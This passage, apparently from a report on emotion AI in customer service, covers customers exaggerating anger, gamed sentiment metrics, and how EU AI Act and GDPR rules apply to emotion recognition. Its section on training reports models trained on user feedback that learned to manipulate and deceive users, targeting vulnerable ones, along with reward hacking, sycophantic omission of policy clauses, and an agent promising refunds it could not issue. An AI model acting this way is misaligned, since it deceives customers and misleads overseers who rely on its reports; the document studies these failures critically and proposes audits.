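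The constitution also rules out deceiving users in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to, which is close to a disclosure test. It also rules out manipulating them psychologically against their own interests, for example through false urgency, exploiting emotions or threats. This second rule would cover the guilt trip and would be hard to reconcile with the strategic displeasure that Fang and colleagues recommend. The phrase "against their own interests" is open to interpretation, since an operator can always argue that customers are better off staying. Anthropic acknowledges the more general problem that a model's good judgement, though it adapts to new situations better than fixed rules do, is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

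These documents describe what the developers intend, but some of their models follow them better than others. In the deception study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied, even when told to. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 lied much more often when told to. An operator that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer could unknowingly remove a protection its customers had. Some harmful manipulation is also illegal in the EU, whichever model a company uses.

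A company can test its own agent without relying on anyone's published values. The code for the deception study is public, and the company could adapt it to its own policies by writing cases in which the customer has a valid claim and is tired, frightened or about to cancel. It could then give the agent its real business instructions and count how many simulated customers leave without what the company owes them.

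## What happens when emotion becomes a score

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A sentiment score can be a fair guide to service quality as long as nothing depends on it. Once a customer credit, a bonus or a model's training depends on it, someone can gain by changing the score without changing the service. Customers can exaggerate their anger, companies can collect good scores without fixing problems, and a model trained on the score can learn to please people by misleading them.

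### Customers who sound angrier than they are

*When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze what happens when a company gives more to customers who sound more upset. Yifan Yu's dissertation, *Algorithms and User Behaviors* (2023), presents an earlier version of the model in full.

In the model, each customer has a natural intensity, which is how angry they would sound with nothing to gain, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can sound angrier than that. The company can't observe either. It has only a detector's estimate of the anger the customer expresses, which includes some random error, and it pays a credit that rises in a straight line with that estimate. The company sets this rule first, and customers then decide how angry to sound. Exaggerating takes effort, and the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. The customer's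 best choice is therefore:

expressed anger = natural anger + ½ × stakes × weight × gaming ability

The stakes are how much the customer cares about the credit, and the weight is how much the company adds to the credit for each extra point of anger.

Suppose two customers are equally annoyed, at 3 points, and both have stakes of 1, but the first has a gaming ability of 4 and the second of 1. If the company pays $1 per point, the first expresses 5 points and the second 3.5, so the better actor gets $1.50 more for the same feeling. If it pays 50 cents per point, they express 4 and 3.25 points, and the gap falls to about 38 cents. Halving the rate removes three-quarters of the unfair gap because customers exaggerate less and each exaggerated point earns less.

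The company in the model loses money when the credit doesn't match the customer's natural anger, and also when anger spreads, as when a furious public review puts off other buyers. If complaints stay private, the company always gains by giving the score at least a little weight, however noisy the detector. Customers as a group lose, because the company adjusts the fixed part of the credit to keep the average payment the same, so they put effort into exaggerating and on average get nothing for it. Those who are naturally angry and good at exaggerating gain at the expense of everyone else. Yu also shows that a company that uses the score at all gives it more weight than would be best for the company and its customers combined.

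### Why a worse detector can be better

In the model, a less accurate detector can, surprisingly, leave the company and its customers better off in total. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this might happen. Suppose a customer receives $20 if the software classifies a complaint as severe, and exaggerating a minor complaint costs the customer $12 in time, effort and embarrassment. With an accurate detector, exaggerating raises the chance of a "severe" label from 5% to 95%. This increases the customer's expected payment by $18, which is more than the $12 cost, so the customer gains by exaggerating. With a less accurate detector, exaggerating raises the chance from 30% to 70%. This adds only $8, so the customer is better off being honest.

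Suppose that 100 of 1,000 customers have severe complaints and sound like it without trying. With the sharp detector, the other 900 all exaggerate and 950 people get the credit, so the label no longer separates severe complaints from minor ones. With the noisy detector, nobody exaggerates, and the credit goes to 70 of the 100 customers with severe complaints and 270 of the 900 with minor ones, so those with severe complaints are still more likely to get it.

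However, the company would do better to keep the sharp detector and cut the credit to $13. Exaggerating would then be worth $11.70, just under its cost, so customers would stop. The credit would go to 95 of the severe complaints and only 45 of the minor ones.

In Yu's model, random error doesn't directly change what a customer gains by exaggerating, because the errors average out. Instead, it makes the company rely less on the score, and customers respond by exaggerating less. The company always loses from the extra error, since it could have given the score less weight even with a good detector. Customers gain on average, and whether their gain exceeds the company's loss depends partly on how much the credit matters to them. A weaker detector is better for society when the credit matters a great deal, and a stronger one is better when it matters very little.

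Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?*, a university article on the research, summarizes this result as "Weak beats strong", which is too simple. The result doesn't justify buying a bad detector, because a bad detector would also deny credits at random to people with serious complaints. Yu more sensibly recommends that regulators limit how much companies can use emotional data. Such limits would reduce exaggeration without adding mistakes.

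The model assumes that the right credit matches how upset the customer is, which is hard to accept for complaints. Under that assumption, a customer who is furious about a trivial delay should get more than one who is calm about a double charge. If the right credit instead depends on what the company did wrong, the company can look that up, and the emotion score loses most of its value.

In the model, the detector's errors are also unrelated to the kind of customer. But the detectors tested on clinical phone calls tended to miss frustration in people who said little. Random errors even out over many complaints, while a customer who always writes "no" and "still broken" would tend to be underpaid.

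AI assistants are also likely to lower the cost of exaggeration. A customer can ask one for a furious complaint in a few seconds and feel no embarrassment. If that cuts the cost from $12 to $1, even the noisy detector is worth gaming.

### Do customers really do this?

*Investigating the Impact of Digital Transformation* (Kan, 2024) tested whether people exaggerate their anger to service agents. In an online experiment, 1,224 participants recruited through Chinese social media complained about a food delivery. The same chatbot answered all of them under one of three names: "Agent Xiaomei", "Human Agent Xiaomei" or "AI Agent Xiaomei". It could pay up to 15 yuan (about $2) in real money and offered 5 yuan.

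After this low offer, participants rated their anger from 0 to 100. They then answered 23 unrelated questions, which gave them time to cool down, and rated their anger again before a second negotiation. Kan told a random half that the agent would see the second rating, and told the others that only the researchers would.

When the agent didn't disclose whether it was an AI or a human, participants who expected it to see their rating reported 62 points of anger, compared with 52 for the others. When the agent was labelled as either one, the two groups were within about two points of each other. Kan concludes that people misrepresent their emotions only when they don't know what they are talking to.

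The changes between the two ratings don't fit that conclusion very well.

| Agent's label | Change in anger, agent would see it | Change in anger, rating kept private | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undisclosed | +2.2 | −5.0 | 7.2 |
| Human | +4.2 | −1.9 | 6.1 |
| AI | +2.0 | −2.1 | 4.2 |

Ratings rose most among participants who thought a human would see their rating. They had started about five points below their comparison group, so the rise doesn't show up in the final ratings. Judging by the change in ratings, people seem to have exaggerated to all three agents. They did so least with the AI, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three with any confidence.

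Kan's follow-up experiment, with 1,210 participants, was more like a real dispute because people could refuse the first offer and hold out for more. It also added an agent labelled as GPT-based AI. Kan asked some participants how much anger they would express and others how much they felt, because asking one person both questions would have revealed the study's purpose. At the start, expressed anger was not clearly higher than felt anger with any agent. Among those who held out, it was clearly higher only with the undisclosed agent.

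Differences in who refused the first offer partly explain why people exaggerated more with the undisclosed agent. With that agent, people who refused complained more often in everyday life than those who accepted, and would give away a smaller share of a lottery win (17% versus 26%). After adjusting for this selection, Kan still found more exaggeration with the undisclosed agent than with the others.

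Hiding the agent's identity didn't raise satisfaction either. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.60 points higher with the agent labelled human, and 0.52 points higher with the GPT-based one, than with the undisclosed agent. *Chatbots in Disguise*, an abstract describing this research, reports that the undisclosed group was the least satisfied, but in Kan's fuller analysis that group didn't differ clearly from the one with the plain AI label.

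So a company has little reason to hide that its agent is an AI, and disclosing it may discourage some customers from faking emotions. That benefit might not last, because Kan suggests that people don't perform for software when they doubt it can read emotions. A company that advertises an agent sensitive to customers' feelings would be telling them that faking might work.

### The customer who stays calm

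Angry customers can get more compensation from human staff too. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* cites a paper by Glikson and colleagues (2019), *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, which examines how cultural values and the intensity of a customer's anger influence compensation. Operators often train AI agents on past conversations, so if staff gave more to angry customers, an agent may learn to do the same even though nobody wrote a rule about anger.

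Paying angry customers more is unfair to calm ones, even if nobody exaggerates. People stay calm for reasons unrelated to how much they have lost. Some, for example, have worked in a call centre and don't want to take their frustration out on anyone. A perfect detector would register their calm, and the company would underpay them because of it.

It also gives them a reason to behave differently next time. If a polite customer learns that her neighbour got $20 for the same problem by being rude, she may open her next complaint with an insult. In Yu's model, the harm that angry customers do to employees is a reason to let software deal with them. But a company that pays customers for anger will get more angry customers, and some of them will reach a human worker.

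### Companies that manage the number

A company that sets a target for sentiment or satisfaction can meet it without improving its service. Suppose managers want 90% of conversations to end at least as positively as they began, the target Anthropic's developer guide suggests. An agent can get closer to that target by closing every chat with "Thank you so much for your patience, have a wonderful day!" Many customers will type "thanks, you too" out of habit, and a classifier will probably count that as positive. These replies raise the score more if the vendor's formula gives extra weight to the end of the conversation.

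Survey results are just as easy to skew. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers had their problem solved and would rate the service 4.5 out of 5 on average, while the other 300 didn't and would rate it 2. If everyone answers, the average is 3.75. If the company instead surveys only customers whose last message scored as positive, including 650 of the first group and 100 of the second, the average rises to 4.17. The company passes a target of 4 without solving any more problems. It could even defend the filter as a courtesy by arguing that annoyed customers don't want a questionnaire.

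The timing of the survey can also raise the score. A customer who rates the chat just after the agent promises a refund is rating the promise, because she doesn't yet know whether the money will come. She would know if the survey arrived ten days later.

A company can also improve its AI agent's average score by having the agent hand over every customer whose mood is getting worse, which leaves the low scores to the workers who take over. Workers have reason to game their scores too, for example by transferring an angry caller again. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* also analyzes companies that use emotion AI to monitor employees who behave strategically, and finds that errors in the detector may make the monitoring more profitable, though those errors could still give workers low scores they don't deserve.

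All of this can happen without bad faith. A team that tries two closing messages and keeps the one with the better sentiment score is doing ordinary product testing. But if nobody checks whether refunds arrived, the team will, over repeated tests, end up choosing whatever makes customers sound pleased when they leave.

### Models that learn what scores well

Training selects in the same way, but much faster. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a separate program that developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer.

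*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human feedback affects a model's tendency to endorse users' false beliefs. As an illustration, suppose a model writes several replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, but the reward model that predicts the scores slightly overrates replies that agree with the customer. This flaw rarely matters when there are two replies to choose from, but when there are 1,000, the chosen reply comes from the extreme top of the range, where a small unearned bonus can easily decide the outcome. Optimising harder against the same reward model can therefore make an agent worse.

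A more capable model won't necessarily avoid the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what the user believes. They can also be sycophantic without openly agreeing, for example by leaving out evidence against the user's view. A service agent might explain the refund policy accurately but omit the clause that rules this customer out.

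In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up button, in settings based on practical uses. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

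This result is old for this field, and the users were simulated, but it still exposes a weakness in how companies check their agents. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of conversations, a manager who reads 50 random transcripts has about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The average satisfaction rating won't reveal the problem either, because the manipulated customers gave good feedback.

Developers still train models on users' reactions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 method called RLUF, which trains a reward model to predict whether real users will react positively. RLUF improved results in live use but also created pressure towards reward hacking, so its developers had to balance positive reactions against helpfulness and safety. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts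 several specific user behaviours over different periods, so developers can see which behaviour the model is exploiting and penalise it. In customer service, they might reward a "thank you" today and penalise a second complaint next week.

Another approach is to make the reward model harder to exploit. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes reward models trained to penalise replies that merely repeat the user's beliefs. It also covers Cooper, a system that keeps updating the reward model during training and uses strict rules to pick out correct answers. Such rules suit refunds, since a program can check whether a payment went through, but they are less useful for judging whether an apology was adequate.

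### Training on satisfaction and cost

If an agent trained only to satisfy customers learns to give money away, an obvious remedy is to penalize its spending. Researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan tried this in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. Their agents handled simulated complaints about cold, late or missing food, and could either keep chatting or issue a voucher. The reward had three parts: the simulated customer's final satisfaction, another model's score for how well each reply followed the company's principles, and a penalty for vouchers. The penalty rose automatically when the agent gave vouchers in more than 30% of conversations and fell when it gave them in fewer.

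| Agent, in the harder set of complaints | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, no special training | 70.0% | 1.91 |
| LongCat-Flash, no special training | 93.3% | 2.18 |
| Small model (7B), trained without the cost penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Same model, trained with a fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Same model, trained with the adjusting penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |
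| Larger model (14B), trained with the adjusting penalty | 27.5% | 3.05 |

The researchers say the 38.8% arises because an agent without a penalty maximises satisfaction by handing out too much compensation. The figures only partly support this, because the same model's customers were slightly more satisfied when the penalty made it give fewer vouchers. The untrained models gave the most vouchers and had the least satisfied customers. Vouchers seem to have been a poor way to please these customers, which is encouraging for companies worried about the cost of good service.

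But the voucher rate is now a target too, and it has the same weakness, because nothing in the reward measures what each customer was owed. If the kitchen has a terrible week and 40% of customers deserve a voucher, an agent that keeps to 30% must refuse at least a quarter of those who deserve one. It would score best by refusing the customers who complain least when refused.

The reward can fail to penalize a promise the agent cannot keep, as the sample conversation with the customer who refused to send a photo shows. The agent promised to "initiate the refund process immediately" and got full marks for logic. But its recorded action was "chat", as it had been on every turn, and the simulation gave it no way to issue or request a refund. A real customer would have left expecting a refund that nobody had been asked to send.

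### Measures that are harder to fake

Repeat contact is a better target than sentiment because it can reveal problems such as a refund that never arrived. A company can still game it by hiding its contact page, or by telling people to wait ten days when it counts repeat contacts for only seven. Repeat contact also doesn't capture poor service that still solves the problem. On Taobao, the AI agent's chats without an escalation were rated 0.858 points lower than comparable human ones, with no clear change in repeat contact, so an operator that had stopped collecting ratings wouldn't have noticed the difference.

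Auditing resolutions is more reliable. Someone takes a sample of closed complaints, works out from the records what each customer was owed, and checks whether they got it. The Meituan researchers used an automated version of this when they tested their agents on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated service tasks. The benchmark compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and separately checks whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. On the airline tasks, the larger trained model gave customers the necessary information 92% of the time but left the database in the correct state only 32% of the time. The model was small, and current ones do better, but a score based on the conversation alone would have hidden most of its failures.

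Audits take time, and people will disagree about cases where the policy is vague. The auditor shouldn't report to the team whose results are being checked, or the team will start managing the audit result like any other metric. Since manipulation may affect only a few customers, the sample should include extra conversations where it would do the most harm, such as those in which customers mentioned money trouble or thanked the agent and left without a payment. Satisfaction ratings and sentiment scores are still useful for finding conversations to read, but they become much less useful once they determine bonuses or are used to train the agent.

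The simplest protection against exaggeration is to stop tying compensation to detected emotion. In Yu's model, this means setting the weight on emotion to zero, which costs the company some profit when complaints are private, but that profit comes from matching credits to feelings. A company that bases credits on the error, the delay and the resulting harm gives up very little, and customers gain nothing by sounding angrier. Some customers will exaggerate the harm instead, but a company can ask for evidence of harm, such as a bank charge, more easily than for evidence of anger.

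Removing the sentiment score from the compensation rule isn't quite enough to keep anger from affecting credits, because the language model still processes the customer's wording. An operator can test for this by giving its agent the same complaint in calm and furious words, with identical records. If the furious version regularly gets a larger credit, the customer's tone is still influencing compensation.

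## Privacy, consent and the limits set by EU law

A customer could object to an emotion detector even if it never made a mistake. Suppose she contacts her phone company about a double charge and chooses not to mention how she feels. With the detector, the company would still learn on Friday that she was frightened and had been since Monday. Greater accuracy strengthens her objection, because the company learns more about her from a reliable detector than from a poor one.

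People read each other's feelings all the time. A clerk can't help noticing when a customer's voice shakes, and few customers would mind. But the clerk's impression soon fades and usually goes no further, while a stored emotion score lasts and other departments can use it. A customer therefore has little reason to object to an agent that softens its tone and keeps no record, but much more reason to object to a "distressed" label that is still on her file when she negotiates her next contract.

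Scoring can also change how customers behave. Like Hochschild's flight attendants, a caller who knows software is rating her voice has a reason to manage the emotions she shows, perhaps by sounding calmer than she feels to keep a bad score off her record.

### Do customers mind?

The closest evidence on attitudes comes from the British regulator's survey, in which most of the vulnerable customers had not told a financial firm about their needs. Some said nothing because they feared a worse deal or didn't want to be treated differently. These customers presumably wouldn't want software to work out what they had held back.

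Kan's experiment on service agents suggests that people adjust the anger they report depending on who will see it. In Han, Yin and Zhang's 2026 experiments, customers thought less of chatbots that mirrored their negative emotions.

None of these studies asked customers whether they would mind a company silently scoring their calls. They might mind less, because silent scoring doesn't interrupt the conversation, or more, because they can't respond to it. The European Commission warns that people are increasingly exposed to emotion recognition without knowing it, so a lack of complaints wouldn't show that customers accept it.

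### Notice and consent when the customer needs a refund

A company could start each call with a recorded message: "We use software to analyse how you are feeling." This is better than secrecy because the customer can complain about the practice, or switch to email if she would rather not have her voice analysed. But if the company has charged her twice and she has to phone to get a refund, she can refuse the analysis only by hanging up without her money. A competitor can't help her either, because only the company that charged her can pay her back.

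Consent is supposed to let a customer refuse to have her emotions read. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, and it may not be if a company makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. A phone company can compare two entries in a customer's account without knowing how she feels, so making her agree to emotion reading or hang up would be a poor way to get consent.

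A company would find it hard to keep a promise of equal service for customers who refuse emotion detection. Customers have no reason to agree to it unless it helps them, for example by bringing in a person sooner. But if it does help, those who refuse get less help, which puts pressure on them to agree. The company can reduce that pressure by giving people who refuse another route to the same benefit, such as a button that reaches a person, so that they lose very little by refusing.

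Even freely given consent covers only the uses the customer had in mind. A customer who agrees to let software bring in a human agent when she sounds upset hasn't agreed to let the sales team see what it detected. It also matters when she is asked, because someone anxious about her rent will press whatever key ends the recorded message. A setting in her online account, which she can change when she is calmer, would better reflect what she wants.

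### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates emotion recognition by name. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images or fingerprint data, that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

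One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain its provisions) distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A phone agent that detects shouting and lowers the volume therefore isn't recognising emotion unless it also concludes that the caller is angry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add that a vendor can't avoid the definition by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

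Three rules apply to systems that meet the definition or come close to it:

- Article 5(1)(f) bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emotion recognition wherever the Act doesn't ban it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, document how they work, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.
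- Article 50(3) requires deployers (the operators, in customer service) to tell people that they are exposed to an emotion recognition system.

The Act sets no figure for "appropriate" accuracy. A detector can agree well with annotators but poorly with customers' own reports, so whether its accuracy counts as appropriate will depend largely on which kind of agreement regulators ask vendors to measure.

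The duty to inform people is modest. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an operator must tell people no later than their first exposure to the system, whether in writing, aloud or with an icon. The duty applies even if the software analyses a recording after the call. The AI Act doesn't require the operator to explain why it is using the system, though data protection law does. The Commission adds that telling people doesn't make an unlawful use lawful.

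The meaning of "biometric data" is disputed. The GDPR's definition covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and the AI Act's definition leaves this condition out. In its guidelines, the Commission applies the Act's definition as written, so a voice analyser can fall under the Act even if it can't tell one caller from another. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, notes that according to one of the Act's recitals, the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority favours this approach, DataGuidance reports. If courts adopted the GDPR's condition, many emotion detectors could fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

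### What applies in December 2026

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on emotion inference at work and on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

Many older guides give a different date for the high-risk duties. For example, UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* gives call centres a date of August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published.

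The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly from that date or they are intended for public authorities. Vendors therefore have an incentive to launch before the deadline and describe later updates as minor. But a new version of a voice-analysis model can detect far less frustration than an older one, as happened on the clinical calls.

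This rule exempts older systems from "this Regulation", not just from its high-risk chapter, so an operator might argue that it needn't tell callers about an older detector either. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the European Commission treats the transparency duties as applying since 2 August 2026, and data protection law separately requires operators to inform people. The exemption expressly leaves the bans in place.

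The bans carry the strongest penalties. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025.

The Commission's guidance is still incomplete. It published guidelines on the bans in February 2025 and final guidelines on transparency in July 2026, but has released only a draft of its guidelines on high-risk systems, in May 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* expects the final version by the end of 2026.

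### A typed complaint

When a customer types "This is the third time I have explained it" and a classifier labels the message "Negative", the classifier is inferring emotion in the ordinary sense. The AI Act's definition doesn't cover this, because the classifier uses her words, not biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the February 2025 guidelines exclude written text from the workplace ban for this reason. The European Commission's 2026 draft also treats sentiment analysis of text as not based on biometric data. The draft's example is the tone of an article, but the same reasoning applies to a customer's complaint.

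The phone company therefore doesn't have to tell her about the label under Article 50(3), and emotion recognition won't be a reason to apply the high-risk duties to the classifier. But if an AI agent is answering her, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that she knows she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider.

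### A customer's voice

The European Commission's draft gives the example of a call centre that measures customers' vocal tone, pitch and volume to estimate their satisfaction or decide when to transfer an angry caller to a person. The draft classifies this as high-risk, even when the purpose is statistical. From December 2026, a phone company using such a system must tell callers about it. The high-risk duties apply a year later, unless the system is exempt as an existing product.

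A vendor might try to claim the Article 6(3) exemption for listed systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm. The draft doesn't rule this out, but the Commission's final transparency guidelines, published two months later, describe all emotion recognition systems as high-risk unless the Act bans them. The exemption also doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a tool that rates individual callers arguably does that.

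CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a caller who spots an unfamiliar transaction on her bank account. Her voice shakes, so the software flags her as frustrated and sends her to a team whose job is to keep customers from leaving. Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, the bank must tell her that it is analysing her emotions. The Act doesn't require the bank to tell her that the result decides who answers her call, or that the team doesn't mainly investigate fraud.

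The legal answer may also depend on how the voice agent is designed. The law probably treats a chained pipeline that scores only the transcript the same way as typed complaints, though no court has confirmed this. A voice-native model may adjust its manner to the caller's tone without producing an emotion label. It counts as an emotion recognition system only if inferring emotion is one of its purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a similar uncertainty about whether the workplace ban covers tools that infer emotions only as a secondary function. An operator that turns on a feature like Google's "affective dialog", which exists to respond to a user's emotional expression, would find it hard to deny that purpose.

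### Typing rhythm

Suppose the phone company's chat window also records how fast the customer types, how long she pauses and how often she hits the delete key, and software infers her stress from the pattern. The European Commission's draft counts the way someone types as a behavioural characteristic, like the way they walk, and includes inferring emotions from keystrokes as an example of using biometric data. The company would have to tell her about the analysis, and the system would be high-risk.

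The chat window might also send the company words that the customer types and then deletes. She might write "I can't pay my rent because of you", think better of it and send "Please refund the second payment". The Act's rules on emotion recognition wouldn't apply to a classifier that read the deleted sentence, because it would be working from text. Many people would consider this a worse intrusion than measuring the pauses in her typing.

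### One tool that scores both sides of a call

Call analysis software often analyzes the worker as well as the customer. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes an imaginary sales team whose software is meant mainly to assess customers' sentiment but can also detect how enthusiastic the sales representative sounds. If the software uses voices, analyzing the customer's emotions is high-risk but allowed, while analyzing the worker's is banned unless it has a medical or safety purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the Commission doesn't extend this exception to general monitoring of stress or burnout. The ban covers virtual workplaces, and the Dutch authority reads it as covering people who work from home.

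The operator may be able to keep the tool. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* concludes that deployers must have safeguards to prevent the software from detecting workers' emotional states. If the phone system records the two speakers on separate channels, the company can send only the customer's channel for analysis. Hiding the worker's score from managers would be a much weaker safeguard, because the software would still produce it. When an AI agent escalates a call to a worker, the software must exclude the worker's voice from the moment they join.

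The ban has gaps that matter to workers. It applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, so it doesn't cover software that scores the wording of a worker's chat messages or call transcripts. It also doesn't clearly cover a manager who averages the anger in customers' voices and ranks workers by the result, since the software infers only the customers' emotions. A worker who gets most of the angry callers would still rank poorly. The ban wouldn't cover the emotion display at the Dutch pension funds, because the software analysed only the customer's voice and showed the result to the employee.

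The law treats workers and customers differently because employers usually have more power over workers than companies have over customers. According to the recital that explains the ban, this imbalance between employer and worker, combined with how intrusive the technology is, could lead to detrimental treatment. A customer can usually change phone companies more easily than a worker can change jobs, but this is less true of a customer whose refund is delayed or who owes money to the company analysing her voice.

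### The bans on manipulation

Two other bans apply to both typed and spoken conversations, because neither mentions biometric data. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only when the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so these bans avoid part of the difficulty philosophers have with unintended manipulation.

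The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what a service agent might do. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that the February 2025 guidelines give the example of deceptive designs that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A guilt trip that delays a cancellation by a minute falls far short of that level of harm. An agent that soothes the double-charged customer into dropping her refund claim might reach it if she then can't pay her rent, but probably not if she only loses the price of a month's phone service.

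The manipulation ban also counts significant harm to a group, so a company that tricks a million people into an unwanted €8 subscription could arguably break it, even though each person loses little. The ban on exploiting vulnerability refers only to harm to a person. It also doesn't list fear, grief or exhaustion as vulnerabilities, although these are what an emotion detector is most likely to find. A shortage of money is easier to bring within the ban, because the ban covers vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. Ordinary consumer law may still prohibit conduct that causes too little harm to fall under either ban.

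### The line between words and voices

Critics can fairly object that the Act defines emotion recognition by the type of data used instead of the harm it could cause. A company that analyses emotion in customers' voices only to produce monthly statistics would be running a high-risk system. Labelling emotion in typed complaints would not by itself make a system high-risk, even if the company gave smaller credits to customers who sounded calm, although these customers have much more to lose.

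The best defence of drawing the line at biometric data is that people have more control over their words than over their voices. A customer can take "I'm frightened" out of an email, but she may not be able to keep her voice from shaking. Few people realise that their typing rhythm could reveal anything. Biometric data are therefore a rough guide to which feelings people have disclosed involuntarily, and involuntary disclosure is central to the privacy objection. The guide fails when software reads text that the customer deleted, or finds signs of distress in wording that she thought was neutral.

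Including words would also have made the definition so broad that regulators might have had to treat almost every service chatbot as an emotion recognition system, because language models always process a complaint's tone. A law could avoid this by regulating what companies do with an inference. For example, it could prohibit using a customer's mood to set a price, whether the company inferred it from her voice or her words. California's upcoming rule on reaching a person within 15 minutes also regulates the service rather than the data, and customers don't have to sound upset to benefit from it.

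Europe's data protection bodies wanted a stricter rule than legislators adopted. In a joint opinion quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban with exceptions for specific purposes such as health and research. Such a broad ban would have been hard to apply to language models, but it would have addressed the concerns of customers who object to any inference of their feelings.

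The line between voice and text may also influence companies' choice of software. An operator that wants to avoid the high-risk duties can score emotion from transcripts instead of voices. Callers would keep more of their privacy, but frustration in short answers tends not to show in transcripts, so people who say little would get less of any help the scores trigger. On balance, the type of data is a sensible basis for deciding when a company must tell people about emotion recognition, because they can't otherwise know what their voices reveal, but a poor basis for deciding what the company may do with the result.

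### Data protection law and the Budapest Bank case

The GDPR fills part of the gap, because it covers any information about an identifiable person. A "Negative" label in the phone company's file on its customer is personal data, whether it came from her voice or her email. The company needs a legal basis for creating the label, must tell her what it is for and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. She can ask for a copy. A label that amounts to information about her health, such as "possible depression", falls under the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data.

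Many companies would rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent as their legal basis. This allows a company to use personal data when it has a genuine need that the customer's interests and rights don't override. A customer can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Getting an emotion label corrected is harder, because even if she tells the company she wasn't angry, the label may still accurately record what the classifier concluded.

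In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ruled on Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices on calls. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that the authority found the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority also held that employees' interests needed a separate assessment because of their subordinate position, which is much the same reasoning as in the AI Act's workplace ban.

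The decision shows that a data protection authority can order an operator to stop analysing customers' voices even if the operator meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The Hungarian authority also treated the voice data as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, which the GDPR regulates more strictly, though it applied extra scrutiny because of the risks of AI. Its reasoning could therefore extend to typed complaints. The phone company would then have to explain why it needs to know that the customer is upset when its records already show two payments and two earlier contacts. But the decision doesn't bind authorities in other countries, and another authority might consider text analysis less intrusive.

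DataGuidance's *Philippines* reports that the privacy regulator in the Philippines, a major centre for outsourced customer service, also addressed AI analysis of calls and the monitoring of call-centre staff in a May 2024 advisory opinion on a particular company's plans. The EU also assesses such uses case by case under the GDPR, but it has added a general ban on using AI to read workers' emotions. An EU company that outsources its calls still has a duty to inform callers. The European Commission treats a company as the deployer even when contractors run the system on its behalf and under its control, so a German phone company that has a contractor in Manila analyse its customers' voices must tell them.
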